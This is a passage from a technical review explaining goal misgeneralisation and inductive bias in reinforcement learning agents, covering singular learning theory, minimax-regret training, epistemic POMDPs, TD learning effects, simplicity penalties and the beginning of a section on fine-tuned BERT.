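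Both studies measure performance by regret, the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy being evaluated. A mouse that gets a return of 0.90 when it could have got 0.95 has a regret of 0.05.

### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Elliott's team measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

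Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by a volume. Suppose training has ended at some setting of the weights, and consider all the nearby settings whose error is less than ε above the error there. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor.)

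If a network has two weights and its error is w₁² + w₂², the region where the error is below ε is a disc. Its area is proportional to ε, so the coefficient λ, which is the exponent of ε, is 1. If the error is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region stretches out along both axes. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. Dividing ε by 16 divides the first area by 16 but the second only by 2. A low coefficient therefore means that many nearby networks do almost as well.

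The coefficient λ can also be read as a description length, roughly the number of extra bits needed to state the weights precisely enough to halve a small error. In a regular statistical model with *d* parameters, λ is always *d*/2, so counting parameters measures complexity correctly. In a neural network, λ can be much lower, and it can differ between two solutions that the same network reaches.

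This is close to the volume hypothesis, but the optimiser also affects the coefficient. When Lau and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the coefficient and improved test accuracy. Valle Pérez's team could not have detected these differences, because they sampled random weights.

### A posterior over policies

In supervised learning, Bayes' rule raises the probability of weights that predict the labels well. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so Elliott and colleagues use regret instead. In their idealised learner, the probability of the weights w after *n* trajectories is

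p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) e^(−nGₙ(w)),

where φ is the prior and Gₙ(w) is the average regret of the policy with weights w, as estimated from those trajectories. Each additional unit of total regret divides the probability by *e*, about 2.7.

Most of the trajectories come from earlier versions of the agent, not from the policy being evaluated. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that the evaluated policy would have been more likely to produce than the earlier version was. If a trajectory has two moves, and the earlier version made each with probability 0.5 while the evaluated policy would have made each with probability 0.8, the trajectory gets a weight of (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56.

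Elliott's team then prove a version of Watanabe's main theorem for this learner. For large *n*, the probability of the region around a locally optimal policy depends on its free energy,

F ≈ nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret and the logarithm is natural. The probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The formula resembles the two-part code for the coloured digits, except that the charge for complexity keeps growing slowly as data accumulate.

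The proof for the best policies assumes that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. The assumption holds if every action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in games of chance. If the best available bet pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, the best expected return is 5, but a lucky agent earns 10.

Suppose a corner-seeking policy has λ = 10 and a cheese-seeking policy has λ = 30 and zero regret. The table gives their free energies for two made-up values of the corner-seeker's regret.

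| Trajectories | Corner-seeking, regret 0.01 | Corner-seeking, regret 0.001 | Cheese-seeking, regret 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 70 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 102 | 276 |
| 20,000 | 299 | 119 | 297 |
| 250,000 | 2,624 | 374 | 373 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 1,138 | 414 |

The two policies are level when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

With a regret of 0.01, the right-hand side is 20/0.01 = 2,000, and the learner switches near *n* = 20,000. With a regret of 0.001, it switches near *n* = 250,000. If the corner-seeker had no regret, the learner would never switch.

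The switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on the free energy. With a regret of 0.01, the learner favours the corner by about eight million to one after 18,000 trajectories, but after 22,000 it favours the cheese by about 500 million to one. Elliott's team call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition, and they predict that ordinary training should also move through plateaus, with regret falling and complexity rising from one plateau to the next.

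### Three phases in an empty room

To test this, Elliott and colleagues used a room of 11 × 11 squares without inner walls. In some levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it was in a random square. The mouse earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, scaled down for each step taken. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could calculate the regret exactly. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that has no critic and makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them.

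The mouse usually went through three phases:

| Phase | Policy | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a direct route to the cheese | 329 |

These averages come from 25 runs that differed only in the random seed, with the cheese placed at random in 60 per cent of levels. The team chose these settings because they produced all three phases most often, in 23 of the 25 runs. As predicted, regret dropped quickly at each transition while the coefficient jumped.

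Training progressed differently under other settings. When the team discounted future reward less, so that a delay reduced its value less, some runs went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. A mouse trained only with cheese in the corner never learns to look for it elsewhere, while always placing the cheese at random gives the mouse no reason to prefer the corner.

A mouse in phase 2 moves only up and left, so it finds the cheese only if the cheese is neither below it nor to its right, and otherwise runs to the corner. Stopping a typical run after 2,000 updates would have produced an agent that showed goal misgeneralisation, even though the cheese was in a random place in most of its training levels. Langosco's team had attributed such failures to a preference for simple goals. The coefficient quantifies that simplicity, but Elliott's team measured it only in networks that had already learned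 each policy.

The coefficient does not simply track regret. During phase 3 it gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, and across the phases it was not a linear function of regret. The team also estimated it using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good. The transition between them often still appeared as a spike or a change of slope. The coefficient could therefore in principle show a change of policy that does not affect reward on those levels, but these estimates were much noisier.

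### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network. Instead, Elliott's team started from the trained weights and let them wander. At each step they added random noise, a pull towards lower regret and a pull back towards the starting point. They then compared the average regret of the networks visited along the way with the regret of the trained network:

estimated λ = 1,000 × (average regret nearby − regret at the trained weights).

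The factor of 1,000 is a setting of the method that also controls how strongly regret restricts the weights' walk. For each network they ran five such walks of 6,000 steps, which took about five hours on a graphics processor.

An estimate of 28 therefore means that regret rose by 0.028 on average, and an estimate of 329 means that it rose by 0.329, which is large because no policy in this room can earn more than 1. The theory defines the coefficient in the limit of very small errors, but in phase 3 these walks reached much larger ones. The estimates are therefore better read as a measure of how easily noise damages each policy than as exact complexities.

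The sampler also adds uncertainty. It probably has some bias with a fixed step size, and the known guarantees for shrinking step sizes rely on assumptions that neural networks seldom meet. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for such samplers.

### From the ideal learner to ordinary training

A Bayesian posterior can move all its probability from one region of weight space to a distant one, but gradient descent has to get there in small steps. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, although it also cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) provides another link. It finds that, among solutions that all minimise the error, adding noise to gradient descent pulls the weights towards those that leave more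 directions free to vary. This supports the idea that learning favours low coefficients among equally good solutions, but it does not explain when a learner switches from a simple policy to a better one.

Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their posterior and SGD an open problem and use the theory only for qualitative predictions. A rough calculation suggests they are right to be cautious. In about 14 per cent of levels with randomly placed cheese, the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse but not against the top or left wall. In these levels, a mouse in phase 1 misses the cheese at least half the time, and a mouse in phase 2 always gets it. This alone gives phase 2 an advantage of about 0.03 in average return. With coefficients of 28 and 126, the formula predicts a switch after 34,000 trajectories or fewer, which the mouse collects in four updates. The actual switch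 came after about 1,000 updates and more than nine million trajectories.

The absolute numbers need not agree, because the posterior depends on the scale of the rewards, which is partly a convention. But the predicted direction of one effect is also wrong. Placing the cheese at random more often means that more reward is lost in phase 1, which should make the switch to phase 2 happen earlier. In the formula that Elliott's team fitted to its runs, raising the share of random levels from 40 to 70 per cent instead delays the switch by about 200 updates.

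So the theory predicts the order of the phases but not their timing, and a simpler account could also explain the order. Moving up and left is correct in every level with the cheese in the corner and in many of the others, so most updates push the network the same way. Going to the cheese requires opposite moves in different levels, which may take longer to learn by gradient descent.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

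*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines which policies a training objective allows, rather than which policy a learner prefers. It defines two types of level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the optimum on the intended goal by more than some amount *C*.

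When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner and stay there without ever reaching the cheese. But if walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is again non-distinguishing, because every policy gets no reward and the mouse has no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

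The danger arises when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common afterwards. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training levels and all levels in use, and the proxy policy loses more than 0.5 in each of them.

Ordinary training optimises the average return on the training levels. No real training run reaches the exact maximum, so suppose training stops at some policy within 0.01 of the maximum. A mouse that always goes to the corner is optimal in 99 per cent of the levels and loses at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training may therefore stop at this policy, which would lose more than 0.5 in use.

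The first theorem generalises this. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, where ε is also the tolerance, then some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the proxy perfectly. If they make up a share β of levels after deployment, that policy then falls short by more than β*C*.

The other objective is minimax expected regret. An adversary sees the policy and chooses the mix of levels on which the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimise that regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, raising the mouse's regret from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5.

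The second theorem rules out this mouse. If policies can see which level they are in, some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret on any mix, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on every mix of levels, including the one it meets in use. The argument does not depend on the proxy goal, so the designer does not need to know what that goal is. Conversely, a policy with small regret under every possible shift must have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

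But a tolerance of 0.01 is much harder to meet in the second theorem than in the first, because the learner has to do well on the worst levels anyone could choose, not just on average. The theorem does not show how to achieve this. It also assumes the adversary chooses perfectly, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if it doesn't.

The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise return, because an adversary that minimises return can choose unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek's team tried minimising return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The mice failed to learn even the easy levels. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing one.

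### Results in three kinds of maze

The team tested both objectives in three kinds of maze, each 13 × 13 squares with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The first was the corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the proxy was "go to the dish". The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with three keys and ten chests in most training levels and ten keys and three chests in the distinguishing levels.

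Ordinary training used PPO on a fixed mix of levels. The first of two adversarial methods keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between testing the agent on new levels, to find those with high regret, and training it on the stored ones. The second also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but could not turn a level with the cheese in the corner into a distinguishing one.

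Both methods need an estimate of regret. One estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. The other used the exact best possible return, which can be calculated in a small maze but usually not in a realistic task.

The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

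| Maze | Share needed by ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some with less |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | Succeeded at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | Succeeded with less if it knew the exact regret, but could do worse than ordinary training if it had to estimate it |

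The agents that failed were still competent but pursued the wrong goal. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. Ordinary training needed more distinguishing levels in the corner maze than in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make a large difference.

The strongest method, which altered levels and used the exact regret, remained highly robust in all three mazes even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, because it found a few such levels and multiplied them. Adversarial training took about twice as long to run as ordinary training, because the agent must also play levels to measure its regret. Extending ordinary training was less effective. In the dish maze, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually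 overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not make the agent as robust as most adversarial methods did in 200 million.

### Where adversarial training failed

In Keys and Chests, the method that alters levels did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. The distinguishing levels have few chests, and an agent that spends its time collecting keys rarely earns a high return on them by chance. Its best past return is therefore well below the maximum possible, so the estimated regret is too low and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs to train on. This error affected the simpler adversary less, apparently because it was less able to act on a bad estimate.

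Very rare levels caused a different failure, because an adversary that only stores and replays levels cannot use one it has never seen. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, only an adversary that could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, prevented goal misgeneralisation.

The team also placed the cheese in every possible square of a single maze and recorded how well each agent did. Several apparently good agents reached the cheese in almost every square but missed it in particular ones. A good average on distinguishing levels can therefore hide a failure that the second theorem would have ruled out.

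The theorem becomes weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a reward lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent gets only one try. Whichever door it chooses, it will be wrong in some levels, so part of its regret is unavoidable. An adversary may keep selecting these levels because their regret is high, leaving the agent little training in mazes where it could still improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds that this does make learning stagnate too early, and proposes a method that continues to learn.

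### Changing the bias while keeping the levels fixed

The most direct evidence about inductive bias in this work comes from the dish maze. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the squares that hold one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The extra copies add no information, but they give the network more connections that respond to the dish. Abdel Sadek's team included them to make the proxy easier to learn.

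They then varied the number of copies of the dish grid. With a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. With more grids, it was much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The mazes and rewards came from the same source throughout, so the encoding must have changed which goal the mouse learned.

The CoinRun experiments lacked this comparison. Here the experimenters strengthened a preference in a direction they had chosen in advance, and the failure became more common. This is good evidence that inductive bias can determine which of two goals an agent learns when few levels distinguish them. The extra grids affected adversarial training much less. The adversary found the distinguishing levels about as easily as before, and enough training on them seems to have outweighed the preference for the dish.

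### Why the proxy comes first, and when coverage helps

The first theorem shows that ordinary training may end at a proxy policy, but it gives no reason to expect that policy over the intended one, since both are within the tolerance. According to the free energy formula, however, if the proxy policy is simpler, a learner will favour it until the accumulated regret outweighs the difference in complexity.

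The same formula suggests why showing the agent more distinguishing levels helps. On a fixed mix, the proxy's regret is roughly the share of distinguishing levels times the average loss in each. In the invented example, a regret of 0.01 could come from a total loss in 1 per cent of the levels. If an adversary raises that share to 50 per cent, the regret rises to 0.5. If the two coefficients stay the same, the agent then switches to the cheese after about 215 trajectories instead of 20,000. On this account, adversarial training leaves the preference for simple policies in place but increases the regret from following it.

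The number of trajectories is only part of the explanation. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, the cheese was placed at random in 60 per cent of levels, but the mouse was still heading for the corner after about 1.2 billion steps. In the corner maze used by Abdel Sadek's team, 200 million steps were enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese, with random placement in only 10 per cent of levels. The experiments differed in their rooms, discount factors and training algorithms, and also in the number of weight updates. Abdel Sadek's team used PPO, which reuses its data and made about 122,000 updates in those 200 million steps. Elliott and colleagues used REINFORCE, which had made 2,000 updates with the same learning rate. How long a proxy lasts probably depends on the amount of optimisation as well as the evidence against it, and the free energy formula has no separate term for optimisation.

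Better coverage of levels is a remedy only if distinguishing levels are available before deployment, either in the training mix or through a simulator that can generate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this requirement explicitly. Moving the cheese in a program is easy, but a designer may be unable to simulate the situations in which a more complicated system's possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

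The reward in those levels must also be correct. Designers usually check rewards in common situations, but distinguishing levels are by definition unusual. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that looks for high regret will concentrate training on the error. For cases with no distinguishing level available, Abdel Sadek's team point to other work in which an agent detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do, at a cost.

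## Guessing games and value learning: causes specific to reinforcement learning

The CoinRun agent learned a policy that earned full reward in training but pursued the wrong goal elsewhere. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a different failure, in which an agent relies too heavily on a rule that may be as good as its training data allow. They argue that this happens because an agent, unlike most supervised learners, often gets several attempts at the same problem and can see how the earlier ones went.

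### A guessing game

Their example turns image classification into a game. The agent sees a small picture of a clothing item from the FashionMNIST dataset and picks one of ten labels. If the guess is correct, the agent earns 0 and the episode ends; otherwise it loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses.

Ghosh's team trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on 10,000 pictures. A DQN estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The team gave the network the outcome of every possible guess on every training picture in advance, so it could not fail for lack of exploration. It learned to choose one label per picture and repeat it. This works on the training pictures, where the first guess is right, but if the first guess on a new picture is wrong, the network repeats it every time.

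The team compared the DQN with two alternatives. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels from most to least probable without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN did worst on new ones.

In this invented example, given the training data, a new picture has a 64 per cent chance of being a shirt, a 16 per cent chance of being a coat, a 16 per cent chance of being a pullover and a 4 per cent chance of being a dress. The table shows the expected number of wrong guesses.

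| Strategy | Memorised picture | New picture |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most probable label | 0 | 7.2 |
| Guess at random among the four labels | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Guess at random, favouring probable labels | 0 | 2.2 |
| Most probable label first, then guess at random | 0 | 1.4 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0 | 0.6 |

Repeating "shirt" loses an average of 7.2 points, because it is wrong 36 per cent of the time and each wrong answer loses 20 points. Even blind guessing does better on the new picture.

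The third strategy suits an agent that cannot remember its earlier guesses. If it names label *y* with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average to hit that label. With no limit on guesses, the expected number of wrong ones is therefore

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1,

where p(y) is the probability that *y* is correct. This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Here the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent should say "shirt" four times in nine.

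Four of the five strategies are perfect on memorised pictures, so inductive bias still plays a part in which one the agent learns. The DQN receives only the picture, so it cannot keep track of its guesses, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it cannot guess at random. But a better bias for recognising clothes would not solve the problem. Even if it raised the chance of a correct first guess to 90 per cent, an agent that repeated that guess would still lose 2 points on average, whereas one that tried the labels in order could lose as little as 0.1.

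### Acting without knowing the environment

Ghosh and colleagues generalise this with a story about a robot that feeds otters. The robot can find the otters by looking through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the windows are the better choice if the robot reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly.

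The map shows where the otters are, but a robot that cannot read it reliably is in much the same position as one without a map. Ghosh's team call this implicit partial observability. A problem is partially observable when an agent's observations leave out something it needs to know. Here the agent needs to know how to interpret its observations, and a limited set of training levels is not enough to determine that.

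A robot that always looked through the windows would lose 5 per cent of its possible reward in training. One that used familiar maps and looked through the windows when a map was unfamiliar would lose nothing, so a tie-breaking preference could in principle select that policy. But the robot becomes familiar with every training map, so ordinary training gives it no practice at recognising when to distrust its reading.

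To make the idea precise, the team define what they call an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision problem whose hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They start with a prior over possible environments and update it on the training experience D. Each episode then takes place in an environment M drawn from the updated distribution, but the agent does not learn which one. A policy's expected return is

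J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. If the prior is correct, this equals the policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy for this problem is also the best one for generalising.

Such a policy generally needs memory, because what happens during an episode gives clues about which environment the agent is in. An agent without memory may need to randomise its actions instead. The best memoryless policy may not even be the best policy for any of the possible environments. Suppose the left lever earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in environment B, the right lever does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. Pulling either lever loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should leave both alone, even though each environment has a lever worth pulling.

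An agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a general remedy. Suppose a reward lies at either the far left or the far right of a tree of paths ten forks deep, and any other endpoint sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so half its attempts succeed. If it also takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each of the other nine forks, only about 19 per cent succeed.

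*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the same formulation to agents that learn from a fixed record of experience. It distinguishes this problem from meta-reinforcement learning, where the tasks vary, because here there is only one true environment and the agent is uncertain about what it is.

### Training several policies together

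Nobody can calculate the distribution over environments for a realistic game, so Ghosh's team approximated it with an ensemble of four policies. They trained each policy with PPO on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalised it for differing from the combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the members agree, the combined policy matches them. If one member goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left 53 per cent of the time.

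The team called the method LEEP and tested it on four Procgen games, training on 200 levels and testing on the full range of levels. Over five random seeds, LEEP's test returns were clearly higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

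Part of the gain came from using several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, though by less than LEEP did. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of taking the highest gave worse results. These comparisons show that the details of the method matter, but not how much of PPO's failure came from acting too confidently in unfamiliar levels. The guessing game isolates that cause much better.

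Inductive bias still matters in this account, because the distribution over environments depends on the prior. In CoinRun, the training levels are consistent with a reward for reaching either the coin or the end wall. An agent that allowed for both possibilities would touch the coin on its way to the wall. But if nearly every network learns to run right, the members of an ensemble trained on these levels will agree, which will hide the ambiguity.

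### Learning values from one's own estimates

Another possible cause lies in how agents learn values. One way to learn the value of a state is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return, which is called Monte Carlo learning. Temporal difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate after every step, moving it towards

r + γV(next state),

where r is the reward just received and V is the agent's own current estimate. The agent does not have to wait for the outcome, but its early targets depend on estimates that are still poor.

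Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes agents generalise less from one state to another. They first consider a table with a separate value for each state and a fixed policy. The error in the table is a sum of patterns over the states, each with a number λ, and under TD learning each pattern shrinks with training time *t* as

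e^(−(1 − γλ)t).

A smooth pattern, which changes little from one state to the next, has λ close to 1, while a pattern that flips between high and low at every step has λ close to −1. Under Monte Carlo learning, every pattern shrinks as e^(−t).

If two states always lead to each other and γ = 0.99, one unit of training time with TD learning removes 86 per cent of the error in the difference between their values, but only 1 per cent of the error in their average. Monte Carlo learning removes 63 per cent of both errors in the same time.

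Neural networks usually learn smooth patterns first, which helps them generalise. In TD learning, those patterns appear last in the training targets, so a network spends its early training fitting abrupt differences between states. Lyle and colleagues argue that this makes the network more likely to fit each state separately, as a lookup table does. When they trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function, the networks interpolated poorly between the training states. The effects of early training persisted, as they did in the maze agents that kept preferences from a first goal.

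To measure this in agents, the team updated a network on one observed step and recorded how much its predictions changed for other states. They repeated this for many steps, collected the changes in a matrix and calculated its approximate rank, which they call the update rank. If the predictions were stored in a table, each update would change only one entry, and the rank would be as high as possible. A network with only one weight would change all its predictions together, giving a rank of 1. A high update rank therefore suggests memorisation.

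DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards developed high update ranks and came to resemble lookup tables, in that their updates affected other states less than those of a randomly initialised network did. Agents trained without reward kept low ranks, as the theory predicts, because their targets contained no abrupt differences. In Procgen, with ten training levels per game, a critic with its own network had a higher update rank than the actors early in training in every game examined.

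These measurements support the proposed mechanism, but they come from states in the training environments. To test whether the mechanism matters in new levels, Lyle's team used policy distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate a finished agent.

### What distillation changes

A fresh network learned to match the action probabilities of a trained PPO agent on states that the agent had visited. It received no rewards and learned no value function. On unseen levels, it clearly outperformed the original agent in five Procgen games: BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. The benefit varied considerably between games.

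This is good evidence for inductive bias in the broad sense, which includes the effects of the learning objective and of earlier training, because the two networks learned similar behaviour on the training levels but behaved differently on new ones. It is weaker evidence that TD learning in particular caused the difference, because distillation also gives the network new starting weights and fixed targets. Lyle and colleagues credit both the fixed targets and the absence of TD updates.

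Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that the TD account explains the benefit only indirectly. Their own theory concerns symmetries. For example, a robot arm may train with its shoulder at four positions around a goal, 90 degrees apart, and then have to work from any angle. They prove a bound on how far a distilled policy can fall short in such cases. The bound improves as the training positions cover the circle more finely and as the ensemble averages more distilled networks.

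The proof relies on strict assumptions, including very wide networks, but its two recommendations each helped even in experiments where the assumptions did not hold. These were to average several distilled policies and to distil on a more varied set of states from the same training environments. Policies produced using both generalised significantly better than the original agent. Since the training environments stayed the same, part of the original agent's failure must have come from how it learned from them.

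More recent evidence also suggests that TD learning is not always a handicap. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents can combine pieces of experience into a longer solution. In one test, agents that had only moved boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, agents that had always trained with some boxes already on their targets had to start with none there.

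Both TD and Monte Carlo agents could combine their experience, and the TD agents did slightly better. Enlarging the critic made much more difference than the choice of learning method. Both kinds of agent struggled to move several boxes to the opposite quarter, partly because a half-finished solution could produce arrangements that never occurred in training. The agents had seen the start and goal positions separately, so the results do not contradict the finding about unseen Procgen levels, but they show that the effect of TD learning depends on the kind of generalisation required.

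### Building simplicity into the network

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed an architecture to change an agent's simplicity bias directly while keeping its tasks and rewards the same. The architecture rescales each input using its running average and spread, provides a direct linear path through the network, and normalises the signals inside the network and before the output.

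SimBa's designers measured the network's simplicity bias using random weights, as Valle Pérez's team had done for Boolean functions. They drew 100 sets of starting weights, calculated each network's output at 90,000 points and broke the resulting pattern into waves. Networks with mostly low-frequency waves got a high simplicity score. SimBa scored higher than the standard network. Replacing the standard network with SimBa also raised average returns on tasks in which simulated humanoids and dogs had to learn to move. Out of a possible 1,000 points, the gains were 570 with the learning algorithm SAC, 480 with DDPG and 170 with TD-MPC2.

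Across twelve architectures, the simplicity score had a correlation of 0.54 with return, rising to 0.79 among those that rescaled their inputs in the same way. However, removing the rescaling from SimBa raised its simplicity score and lowered its return. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score doesn't capture the benefit of rescaling because it is measured on evenly spread inputs, unlike those an agent encounters. The architecture may also help by making training more stable, so the gains don't isolate the effect of simplicity.

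Lee's team measured returns on the same tasks the agents trained on, so their results show that the architecture helps agents learn, but not whether it helps them in new environments. Hessel and colleagues replaced hand-set choices, such as reward clipping and a fixed discount factor, with components that adapt during training, and their experiments have a similar limit. The adaptive system did better on many of 28 control tasks that nobody had tuned it for, but it trained on those tasks first.

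### Penalising complicated policies

Results on unseen levels come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They measure how much a network's output bends as one input gradually changes into another. They blend two examples from the data, record the outputs along the way and fit a polynomial. If c_k is the coefficient of the term of degree *k*, the effective degree is

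ED = Σ |c_k| k,

averaged over many pairs of examples. A fit with coefficients of 0.4 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 3 has an effective degree of 0.7. Across 27 training set-ups for an image network, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy.

Gradient descent can reduce the effective degree, so the team added this measure to the training loss as a penalty. They trained PPO agents with the penalty on 500 levels of each of four Procgen games, using three random seeds, and tested them on unseen levels. The penalty raised the final test return in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and made agents learn faster in Jumper. This is more direct evidence than SimBa's that a simplicity bias can help agents in new levels, although three seeds are few and some of the gain may come from better learning in general.

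Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty only to the actor. They reasoned that a policy should respond smoothly to small changes, but that a critic must sometimes make sharp distinctions, such as between standing near a cliff edge and stepping over it. Lyle's team found that abrupt value differences harm generalisation, but an accurate critic may need some of them. This conflict is a reason to prefer separate networks for the actor and the critic, or to distil the policy afterwards.

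Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, used data to decide which networks training should favour. They trained a predictor to estimate from an agent's weights how well it would do in unseen environments, then added the prediction to the PPO loss. In CoinRun, they based the predictor on 3,000 agents, each trained on 20 levels and tested on 500 others. Agents trained with the new loss generalised better than ordinary PPO agents. But the experiment changes more than the inductive bias, because the predictor learned from scores in environments outside the agents' training sets, which gives the new loss information that ordinary PPO lacks.

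A stronger preference for simplicity can also fail to remove a shortcut. Zhang's team joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to classify the image. Networks trained with and without the penalty were both about 99.9 per cent accurate. When the team randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about 48 per cent in both cases, because both networks had relied only on the digits.

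The four Procgen games did not test for this problem, since the behaviour that earned reward stayed the same in the unseen levels. In CoinRun with the coin moved, running right may well be a simpler policy than seeking the coin. If so, a complexity penalty could make goal misgeneralisation more likely even as it helps the agent get past unfamiliar obstacles.

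## Fine-tuned language models: which feature or trait they pick up

Before fine-tuning a language model, researchers can measure some of the preferences that its earlier training left in its weights. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* to explain a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT took "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. It relied on word overlap even though 10 per cent of the overlapping pairs in its training data were not labelled as implications. Yet BERT had the information for a better rule, since other researchers could recover who did what to whom from its activations with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

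### Extractability and evidence

Lovering's team studied tasks in which a target feature always determines the right answer and a spurious feature often accompanies it in training. They predicted which feature a model would use from two quantities.

Extractability is how easily the model can detect a feature before fine-tuning. The team measured it by description length, much as researchers did for the colours and shapes of digits, so a feature that the model can learn to detect from few examples has a short description. To compare two features, the team divided one length by the other:

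relative extractability = (description length of spurious feature) / (description length of target feature).

A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to detect.

Evidence is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target feature. In these experiments, only such examples distinguish the two features.

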